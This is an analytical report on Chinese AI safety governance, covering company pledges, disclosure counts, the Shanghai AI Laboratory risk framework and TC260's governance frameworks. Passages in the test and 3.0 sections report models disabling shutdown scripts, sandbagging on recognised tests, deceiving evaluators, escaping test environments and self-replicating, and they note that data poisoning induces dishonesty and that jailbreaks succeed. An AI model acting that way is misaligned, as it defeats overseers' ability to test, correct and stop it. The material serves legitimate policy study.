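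CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and test datasets, and by encouraging them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as references (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). By July, 18 companies had reported, and CAICT had put summaries of 43 practices on a public website. Concordia AI found these "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies. CAICT suggests that future tests could help confirm the disclosures, which implies that it had not yet checked them systematically.

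### Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Z.ai (Zhipu) signed both pledges, but the evidence conflicts on whether it has kept its main promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) lists the framework as published and its implementation as in progress. A month earlier, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. The institute's 2026 index recorded no published framework as of 3 June.

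The November entry may have counted a description of Z.ai's risk assessment process as a framework. In December 2025 the institute credited Z.ai with sharing more about that process. The later finding is more reliable, because a published framework should be easy to find.

Z.ai decided in August 2026 to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, which is better evidence of restraint than anything it has signed. The delay fits the open-source clause in the Chinese pledge more closely than any threshold in the Seoul text, since Z.ai has published none. But there is no sign that Z.ai cited either pledge, so the match may be a coincidence.

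DeepSeek signed only the domestic pledge. According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), the company states in a public document on its models and training that it evaluates the models' safety, simulates attacks on them and has internal systems for managing risk. Mint reports that DeepSeek's guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, recommends limited permissions and human approval for significant operations. These statements describe procedures and advice but do not show how any particular model performed.

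DeepSeek has also published at least one unflattering result. Its technical papers show that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, succeeded up to three times as often on its models as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a separate "risk control system" solved the problem. But Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that testers at the China Media Project still easily obtained instructions for making weapons and dangerous drugs on DeepSeek's own website. Such a system would also have no effect when people download the weights and run the model without it. A company interested only in its reputation would probably have left the result out, even if few people read the papers.

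Alibaba, the largest of the three, has the closest visible links to the drafters. CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for guidance and support on the 2026 report, and presents Alibaba's compliance system as an example to others. Mint lists the principles of Alibaba's Qwen models as reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba signed only the domestic pledge.

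Alibaba's researchers have nevertheless worked on controlling advanced AI. In January 2025, a team from its DAMO Academy published a study of whether a debate between two strong models could help a weaker one supervise them. The team wanted ways to oversee AI more capable than its supervisors, which is close to the concern behind the American frameworks. The study shows that Alibaba has people who understand the problem, but not that they have any say over its releases.

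None of the three is known to have a full public framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, produced the most comprehensive Chinese document of this type with Concordia AI. A company may have published one between the June 2026 check on Z.ai and late 2026.

### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. All but Moonshot and StepFun had signed the December 2024 pledge, if Volcano Engine's signature counts for ByteDance.

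| Finding | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not explained in press accounts | 13 | 1.5% |

The first three figures come from a Reuters story in The Indian Express, and subtraction gives the remaining 13 releases. Some of those 13 may have come with general statements about safety, which SemiAnalysis did not count as results.

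A release counted as a disclosure only if it gave a specific result for a named model. Results on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities qualified. According to Arab48, the researchers checked model cards (short documents describing a model), release notes and technical reports, and accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion. A statement that a company had trained its model for safety did not qualify.

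A single toxicity score would be enough to meet the definition, but the researchers did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a flagship and nine smaller versions, and published a thorough report on the flagship alone, would score 10%. Companies that release many small variants will therefore look worse than those that release a few large models. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, partly because companies name and divide their models differently. The total also includes 116 research models, and the public may expect less of these than of the 741 models intended for products.

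The 3.6% figure is based only on what companies had published. A developer could have tested all its models and kept the results private, so the figure doesn't measure how often Chinese developers test. The study also includes no comparable figure for US companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or similar documents for some major launches, but nobody knows what share of all their releases would meet the study's definition.

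US companies have an uneven record on their own promises too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight pledges from 2023. Scores varied widely, with OpenAI's the highest at 83%. That score covers a broader set of promises than the 3.6% figure, so the two can't be compared.

SemiAnalysis's count is also a poor test of whether companies kept the Chinese pledge. The review starts in 2021, so it includes years of releases from before the pledge. Signatories promise to test their models and to disclose capabilities, limitations and potential risks, but they don't promise to publish test results. A company could therefore keep the pledge and add nothing to the 31. Comparing signatories with non-signatories, before and after December 2024, would be more useful, but with only two non-signatories it would provide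 only limited evidence.

According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities in all three areas of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This separate finding is more relevant to capability thresholds, and small variants cannot distort it because it concerns only the most advanced models. Companies may still have run such tests privately or covered one or two of the areas.

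### Why companies might stay silent

Cost could explain some of the missing test results. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon takes specialists and time, and repeating the test for every small version would be wasteful. A start-up may reasonably spend the money on its next model instead. This explanation is weaker for Alibaba and Tencent, which can afford the tests. Cost also does not explain why a company would withhold results it already had.

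Releasing a model's weights may reduce a developer's incentive to publish test results. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how widely Chinese developers now release weights. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has opened some of its flagships. A developer might leave testing to outsiders such as METR, who can test a model once its weights are public. It might also fear that publishing a bad result would draw attention to a danger it could no longer remove, since it cannot recall downloaded copies. Testing before launch therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Of the 31 results that SemiAnalysis found, 22 appeared only after launch.

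Chinese companies may also report to the authorities instead of the public. In its report, CAICT tells companies to complete a security assessment and an official filing before they launch a generative AI service. CAICT also runs its own tests, using a safety benchmark it developed with more than 30 organizations. The benchmark has over a million test items and covers prohibited content, data security and social ethics. Its 2025 update includes a category for frontier risks. In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models for assessment in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

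This explanation works well for harmful content, privacy and other subjects that Chinese regulators care about, but less well for biological weapons or loss of control. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess risks according to a model's capabilities. If no regulator requires dangerous-capability tests, regulators are less likely to have the missing results.

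### Convergence and the three accounts

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies were converging. He pointed to similar promises and sometimes identical language, and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese pledge. In his view, China often issues a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. In 2023, for example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on AI risk.

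If the pattern held, more Chinese companies would be expected to join the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI did so within ten days of Singer's article, but fourteen of the Chinese pledge's seventeen original signatories never joined. Singer also recognized that the Seoul commitments centered on red lines, while the Chinese pledge did not. He suggested that Beijing might see red lines as too restrictive while it was relying on AI for economic growth.

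The AI Frontiers article, which Singer co-wrote nine months later, still describes the two pledges as closely matched but is more guarded about conduct, judging that frontier safety in China remains secondary to development and growth. Lingua Sinica is more sceptical, arguing that China's enthusiasm for regulation has not made its models hard to jailbreak. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Singer was mainly comparing promises and the sceptics mainly judge results. They still disagree about how much a promise is worth without thresholds. On the norm discussed here, the sceptics have the better case, since an unpublished baseline with no stated consequence cannot delay a release.

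Internalization has the least support. Z.ai's delay, DeepSeek's unflattering jailbreak figures and Alibaba's research suggest that some people at these companies take the dangers seriously. But none of them is known to have bound itself to a capability threshold, and behaviour that would show acceptance of the norm has appeared only once so far, in Z.ai's own account of its decision to delay.

Strategic mimicry can explain the English preamble, the generic disclosures and CAICT's claim, when announcing the revision, that foreign participants had praised the pledge highly. But drafters seeking foreign approval should have included thresholds and a public framework, which are the most recognizable features of the American model and easy to publish if nobody audits them. They left out both. They may have worried that a public promise to stop would cause trouble at home, but then domestic priorities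 shaped the text more than the desire for foreign approval did.

Localization explains the text best. CAICT kept the testing, directed it at industries that the government wants to modernize, added data and infrastructure security, and removed the promise to stop. It also put a state-linked body in charge of collecting reports and certifying models. This matches two parts of the earlier prediction, that a Chinese developer would drop the promise to stop and send its results to an agency. Little public evidence supports the third part, that it would keep the tests for dangerous capabilities.

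The drafters therefore seem to have pruned the norm's core. The pledge omits the idea that preventing severe harm takes priority over releasing a model on time. They localized a broader norm of organized testing and security, which Chinese companies could follow faithfully without adopting capability thresholds.

The signatories may also have had different motives from the drafters. Singer notes that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities, and that a similar self-discipline pledge by the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects rules to follow again has good reason to sign early, whatever it thinks of the contents. CAICT could therefore have sincerely rebuilt a foreign norm while some companies engaged in strategic mimicry, signing only to please the ministry.

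## The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI risk framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Chinese researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, includes the thresholds missing from the Chinese companies' pledge. The first version came out in July 2025, alongside the conference that launched the revised pledge, and the second in July 2026. The framework sorts AI models into three risk zones and recommends that developers halt work on a model in the worst zone, but no company has to follow it.

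### From a threat scenario to a risk zone

The framework covers three dimensions of each danger. A companion document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), defines the deployment environment as the setting in which a model operates, including its users and the oversight available. The threat source is the person or thing that could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a misaligned model. The enabling capability is what the model, running without extra safeguards, must be able to do for the harm to occur.

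The framework uses this analysis to set red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. In its first report on tests under the framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) described the yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. Developers can routinely deploy models in the green zone as long as they keep monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

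In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal (the threat source) might give an AI agent hacking tools and a connection to a company's network (the deployment environment). The agent is much more dangerous if it can carry out the whole attack by itself, from finding a weakness to reaching its target (the enabling capability). The laboratory tests for this capability by having models attack simulated systems. It also uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, to estimate how much a model could help a human attacker. In these exercises, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from a failed first attempt. In July 2025 the laboratory concluded that no model it had tested crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, which put them all in the green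 zone.

Assigning a model to a zone based on its test scores still requires judgement. The tests measure what a model does in a sandbox, but a red line describes harm in the world, so someone has to decide how capable a model must be for that harm to become likely. The three dimensions help organize that decision but provide no formula for it.

### The tests of July 2025 and February 2026

The first round covered 18 models, including eight Chinese models (from Alibaba and DeepSeek), nine American and one French. Thirteen had downloadable weights. The second round, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, covered 13 newer models. Eight of these came from six Chinese companies, including Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot, but none from DeepSeek. Both rounds included standard models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

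| Risk area | Zones in July 2025 | What changed in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green | 17 more complex scenarios, for a total of 32 test environments |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | New reasoning models proved more persuasive than earlier ones |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New tests of how flawed training data causes dishonesty |
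| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | New tests of agents that learn unsafe shortcuts from their memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario with limited resources and a threat of termination |
| Collusion between agents | No zone | No update |

No model crossed a red line in July 2025. Collusion received no zone because it depends on how several agents interact, and tests of a single model's capability cannot measure that. The laboratory also found that newly released models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

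The February report's overview table omits the July table's column of zones, so the tables cannot show whether models as a group moved towards a red line. The report concentrates on harder tests and possible remedies. For example, the researchers trained models to resist manipulation by other models, which reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. In another experiment, contaminating 1 to 5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against bad habits it had picked up.

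Both sets of results are now out of date. Z.ai's entry in the second round was GLM-4.7, and by August 2026 the company was releasing GLM-5.3. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform is separate from the laboratory's tests, but its results are a good reason not to assume that the green zones of 2025 still apply.

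The laboratory trains its own models, the Intern series, but neither round included any of them. It therefore applied its thresholds only to other developers' models, which is little evidence of how it would act if a threshold blocked one of its own releases.

### What a yellow zone means for an open model

Most of the models in the first round were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and most were open. The framework calls for controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but this came too late for the open models, because a developer cannot control a model that anyone can download. The second version has the same problem. Its measures for yellow-zone models include checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it is deployed. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, all three require users to reach the model through the developer.

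A companion document, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai and published in November 2026, adapts the framework's zones to open-weight models. Under it, developers should fine-tune a model for harmful purposes before release to find out what an attacker could get from it. A model belongs in the green zone only if its risk would remain acceptable after such tampering. For a yellow-zone model, developers should release in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model through a hosted service while they decide whether to release the weights. They should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If they discover the danger after release, they can only rely on hosting platforms and other defenders to limit the harm.

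The companion document adds societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to the three dimensions. A model crosses a threshold when its danger exceeds what the society receiving it can absorb. This makes sense for a product sold in one country, but downloadable weights become available to well-defended and poorly defended societies at the same time.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for open models that are well below the capability of the best closed ones, arguing that they add little risk. This would suit Chinese developers, many of which release weights and trail the American leaders. But an open model that is a year behind could still be the most capable one criminals can use without restrictions, since the owner of a closed model can refuse requests and ban accounts. Tse and colleagues partly address this by recommending lower capability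 thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

They leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does. The main framework covers it.

### Borrowed parts and the AI-45° Law

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI took much of the framework from abroad. Its central idea, capability thresholds, comes from METR and Anthropic, and the laboratory's reports cite both. The cyber tests separate help for a human attacker from attacks by an autonomous agent, a distinction the laboratory credits to Google. Some of the testing software came from Britain's AI Security Institute.

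The sequence of steps comes from general risk management. The laboratory's project site, AI45Lab, lists them as identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Most of these are familiar from industrial safety, and Tse and colleagues cite the international standard on risk assessment techniques, IEC/ISO 31010. The French non-profit SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) five months before the Shanghai framework. The two documents have almost the same title, and both move from identifying risks to analysing and treating them. Both could have started from the same standards, so the similarity does not show that either side copied the other.

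The most distinctive local element is the "AI-45° Law", which researchers at the laboratory proposed in 2024. On a graph of safety against capability, balanced progress follows the 45-degree diagonal. A developer that improves capability faster than safety falls below the line.

The 45-degree rule is a principle rather than a measurement because capability and safety have no common unit. If a model gains 10 points on a capability test and 5 on a safety test scored out of 100, its progress has an angle of about 27 degrees. If the safety test were scored out of 200, the same improvement would count as 10 points and the angle would be 45 degrees.

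The law, however, presents safety as a partner of development, which suits a government that wants AI to drive economic growth. Acharya would call this framing. The framework keeps the duty to suspend and still covers biological weapons and loss of control, whereas the company pledge prunes the norm and omits anything that might stop a release.

The framework's coverage of persuasion is weak evidence of localization. The Chinese government has long policed online opinion, which could explain the coverage, but the first version of OpenAI's framework also included persuasion.

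### Whom the framework binds

The framework is not legally binding, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI cannot order a company to stop. The companion is also worded as recommendations. No commercial developer is known to have adopted either as company policy, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison come from developers outside mainland China.

The laboratory director's Tsinghua University page lists the July 2025 test report as adopted by "international AI safety institutions" but names none. Such institutions could not normally delay a commercial release.

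Z.ai has come closest. Three of its employees are among the eight contributors to the companion, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then gained access, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This adds detail to the company's decision in August to hold back the weights, but doesn't show that the framework caused it. The framework's second version appeared a month before the decision, but the companion came three months after it and may simply describe what Z.ai had already done. Z.ai could settle the question by publishing its own thresholds and stating which zone each new model falls into.

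Interest in thresholds extends beyond Z.ai. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the report or commented on it. The conference states that the report does not represent the position of any institution, so it does not commit these companies to its recommendations.

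### How foreign safety ideas reach Chinese experts

Concordia AI fits the definition of a norm entrepreneur well. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, more than a year before the framework appeared, its founder, Brian Tse, called for international consensus on red lines for AI. Concordia has since promoted the idea through a newsletter, a monitoring platform and an annual forum in Shanghai. As a small social enterprise with many foreign contacts, it risks looking like an agent of outsiders, which Acharya says can block localization. Its partnership with a state-backed laboratory probably reduces that risk.

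The laboratory has better access to officials. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher there, wrote a commentary on the state's own safety framework for the Chinese internet regulator's website. He praised a shift from merely preventing risks towards keeping AI under human control. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing helped write that framework. Ideas can therefore pass from researchers to regulators without any company adopting them first.

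Many of the foreign ideas arrive through joint work. Tse sat on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two prominent Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists Concordia among its affiliations, alongside Oxford and SaferAI. These experts are not simply learning from the West, because they help write the foreign documents that they later cite at home.

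Norms can also spread through face-to-face meetings. Bengio spoke at Concordia's Shanghai forum in July 2024 and again in 2026. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and now warns about AI, discussed safety privately with Chinese officials.

Foreign ideas also reach a much larger audience through online translations and summaries. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. It estimates that two of the essays, *AI 2027* and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, each reached more than a million readers. About 85% of the articles and posts took no position on the essay they covered.

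Editors often removed the parts about China. Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. One financial news site published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual editors probably made most of these choices, because the original essays are freely available in China. The effect resembles Acharya's pruning, in that the coverage keeps the warning about losing control of AI without the claim that China is the adversary.

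Duff suggests that this coverage could influence officials and AI companies, citing Matt Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics and journalists feed foreign debates into regulation. His own figures measure only exposure, and a neutral summary doesn't show that its writer or readers agreed with the essay. He also found little coverage by state-affiliated outlets.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

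In February 2025, several of the same experts gained a formal platform when the China AI Safety and Development Association launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which test models and conduct research. However, it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, and it had shown few signs of testing models when the study was written.

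The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the think tank that drafted the company pledge. Its leading figures include Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. This arrangement spares the government from choosing one institution to lead on AI safety and lets it take part in safety talks without imposing new duties on Chinese developers.

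The association's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name translates roughly as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Chinese official language usually puts development first, so the Chinese order may simply follow convention, but foreign safety institutes would probably prefer the English order.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backs the association mainly because it wants to participate in global governance. The timing supports this view. Britain and the United States had created safety institutes, those institutes were beginning to work together, and China needed a body that could meet with them. The association's lack of a testing programme also supports it, since a government worried mainly about dangerous models would want to examine them.

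There is stronger evidence that the experts were persuaded than that the government was. A small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about advanced AI in the late 2010s, before any safety institutes existed to imitate. The association also concentrates on catastrophic risks. If it only needed a seat at meetings, it could have chosen easier subjects such as bias and privacy, the more immediate harms that several newer institutes abroad focus on.

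The experts' influence on China's leaders is less clear. Singer and colleagues think a 2025 speech by Xi Jinping may reflect the group's influence, but leaders have many advisers, so similar language doesn't show that the ideas came from this group. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, publicly warned three months later that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. His warning shows that someone with access to the leadership shares the concern, but it doesn't show what he told the Politburo or whether its members agreed.

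Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of the association's influence at home, based on how seriously top leaders discussed frontier risks and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang spoke about safety there, and the Shanghai framework appeared at the same time. But the framework was voluntary, and the companies' revised pledge still had no thresholds. Xi himself gave the keynote at the 2026 conference, which DigiChina's *Forum* describes as a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of global AI development. Both speeches show high-level attention, but a government seeking international influence would also be expected to give such speeches.

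The government and the experts can support the same association for different reasons. The Shanghai framework keeps the parts of the norm that could stop a release, which makes it plausible that its experts have internalized the norm. But they gave up little, since the restrictions would fall on other people's models. A desire for a place in international forums explains more of the government's record so far. This would be strategic mimicry only if officials also rejected the norm's demands. They have let experts write thresholds but have not enforced them, so they may not have decided yet whether to accept those demands.

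## The Chinese state's AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing to an official Chinese position on dangerous AI capabilities. TC260, a state committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity and AI, has rewritten it every September since 2024. The committee drafts the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator.

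Each version of the framework lists risks, pairs them with countermeasures, and advises developers and users. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and names Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. No version is binding, so none can require a developer to stop at a given level of capability. The versions show which dangers Chinese officials and their advisers recognize, and that list has become more like the American one.

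### From a distant risk to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already included two of the main dangers in the American frameworks. One was that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is close to OpenAI's concern about helping novices, but TC260's framework sets no baseline or test for it. The other was loss of control, in which future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. TC260 put this last in its list of risks, under ethics, just after changing attitudes to employment and fertility.

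Version 2.0 covered weapons in more depth than version 1.0, warning that terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge. One countermeasure they quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, already appeared in version 1.0 in almost the same words.

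Version 2.0 made a larger change on loss of control. It proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations and added a principle on keeping AI under human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor, wrote in an official commentary that the principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival, China Daily reported.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing loss of control partly as something that had already happened. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists flaws of AI models that include taking permissions and resources without authorization, deceiving evaluators, hiding capabilities and refusing instructions. A box cites industry reports that some models disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, others performed worse on purpose once they recognized a test, and others broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve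 their scores. The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though the box names no company.

The preface to 3.0 adds a concern about recursively self-improving AI, because the speed and direction of progress might then exceed human foresight and control. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, finds that 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks in the American debate. That would include weapons, although the commentary cites no specific clause.

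| Danger | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility, listed under ethics | A principle of its own, with emergency controls | A flaw of existing models, with reported cases |
| Weapons knowledge | Non-experts need less skill | Terrorists could retrieve the knowledge | Covered, on OhmyNews' reading |
| Deception of evaluators | No clause | Not among the main additions that Sheehan and Singer describe | A named risk, with examples |
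| Catastrophic risk | Term absent from the English text | Discussed as runaway and extreme risks | A call to develop shared principles for dealing with it |

Deception matters more in practice than the other additions because China's approach relies heavily on testing. If a model can recognize a test and hide what it can do, a good result does not show that it is safe. The drafters acknowledge this problem in the box.

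### How the framework grades risk

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems but gave little detail. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 grades risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches countermeasures to the grade. Sector regulators are supposed to adapt the scheme to their own industries.

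A draft national standard of July 2026 describes the procedure more fully. According to China Briefing (2026), a publication for foreign businesses, assessors would consider the likelihood of each risk and the severity of its effects. The strictest applicable level would then become the level for the whole application. The draft lists the type of task, such as decision support or autonomous control, in place of the framework's scale of use.

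Suppose a hospital group uses one general-purpose model for two jobs. The levels below are invented because the real ones would depend on sector rules.

| | Writing appointment reminders | Adjusting drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Hospital administration | Treatment |
| Level of intelligence in use | Drafts text for staff to approve | Plans and acts without approval |
| Scale | One clinic | Forty hospitals |
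| Risk of leaking patient data | Moderate (2) | Considerable (3) |
| Risk of physical harm | Low (1) | Major (4) |
| Overall level | Moderate (2) | Major (4) |

Under the strictest-level rule, the overall level is the highest individual level, so the hospital group cannot offset a danger to patients by protecting their data well. It could probably lower the overall level without changing the model by making a doctor approve every dose.

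A capability threshold, by contrast, applies to the model itself, whatever customers plan to do with it. Any safeguards triggered by OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, would also cover a version that writes reminders. The developer has to act before it knows who the users will be.

Grading by use works well for medical errors, which depend on where and how a hospital uses the model, but less well for weapons risks. A model on a developer's server has no application scenario or users yet, but someone could still steal it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot know the model's application scenarios or users in advance. The level of intelligence partly measures capability, so a more powerful model might receive a higher grade. But a grade only helps a regulator or company choose countermeasures, whereas the Shanghai thresholds come with a recommendation to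 suspend work.

The state came closest to a capability trigger in version 1.0 of the framework. In it, TC260 proposed that developers register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold" and protect them throughout their life cycle. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and these duties are lighter than having to withhold a model.

### Domestic priorities and the meaning of *anquan*

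TC260 grafted the newer dangers onto priorities that the Chinese government already had. Version 3.0 calls for equal emphasis on development and safety but makes promoting AI innovation the "first task". It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision with some room for mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes come with conditions for exempting companies from liability.

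The framework's priority on innovation is in tension with the value behind capability thresholds, that preventing severe harm comes before releasing a model on time. It leaves some room for that value, since TC260 also calls for timely measures against risks to human survival. But anyone who wants to delay a model will probably have to justify the delay.

Unlawful content is a second domestic priority. Version 3.0 describes attackers who use hidden instructions to get past a model's safeguards, and the harm it mentions is the output of unlawful information. An American framework would more likely mention a weapon or a cyberattack. Version 1.0 also listed threats to "ideological security". Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they doubt that the newer concerns will displace it.

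Versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework also list the risk that certain countries will use export controls and technological dominance to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. Developers cannot reduce this risk by testing their models, because the threat comes from foreign governments. OhmyNews concludes that American technology controls are part of what China means by AI risk.

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI *anquan* can therefore refer to anything from extreme risks to a model's cybersecurity or the control of political content. The framework's official English title uses "safety", although the text of version 1.0 also refers to "safety and security risks". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "security" instead.

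The supply clause still shows a domestic priority, but the ambiguity of *anquan* makes it weaker evidence that the drafters deliberately changed a foreign norm. A reliable supply of chips is an ordinary matter of *anquan* in Chinese, so the drafters may not have stretched a foreign concept to include a grievance against Washington, even though export controls look out of place on a list of safety risks in English.

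### Guidance, standards and obligations

Chinese companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but ignoring it may have consequences. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, and said that following it could win users' trust.

TC260 has also moved quickly from guidance to standards. It published a draft plan of AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a standard on grading, which led to the July 2026 draft.

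National standards of this kind are usually recommended rather than mandatory. According to China Briefing, regulators still often use them to assess compliance with binding laws, including the personal information law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. State-owned companies may also require suppliers to meet a standard before the law does. Recommended standards therefore have some force, but mostly on subjects that existing laws already cover.

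AI agents have received the most direct attention. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They must also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say.

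These duties address loss of control more directly than the Chinese company pledge does. But a duty to "improve" an ability is hard to breach, because a company can point to almost any progress as evidence of compliance.

| Instrument | Status in autumn 2026 | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Guidance | AI development and use in general |
| Grading standard | Draft, and likely to be recommended only | AI applications, according to their risks |
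| Agent policy of May 2026 | Issued by three government bodies | AI agents |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting, and intended to be mandatory | AI agents |
| Filing and security assessment | Required before launch | Generative AI services |

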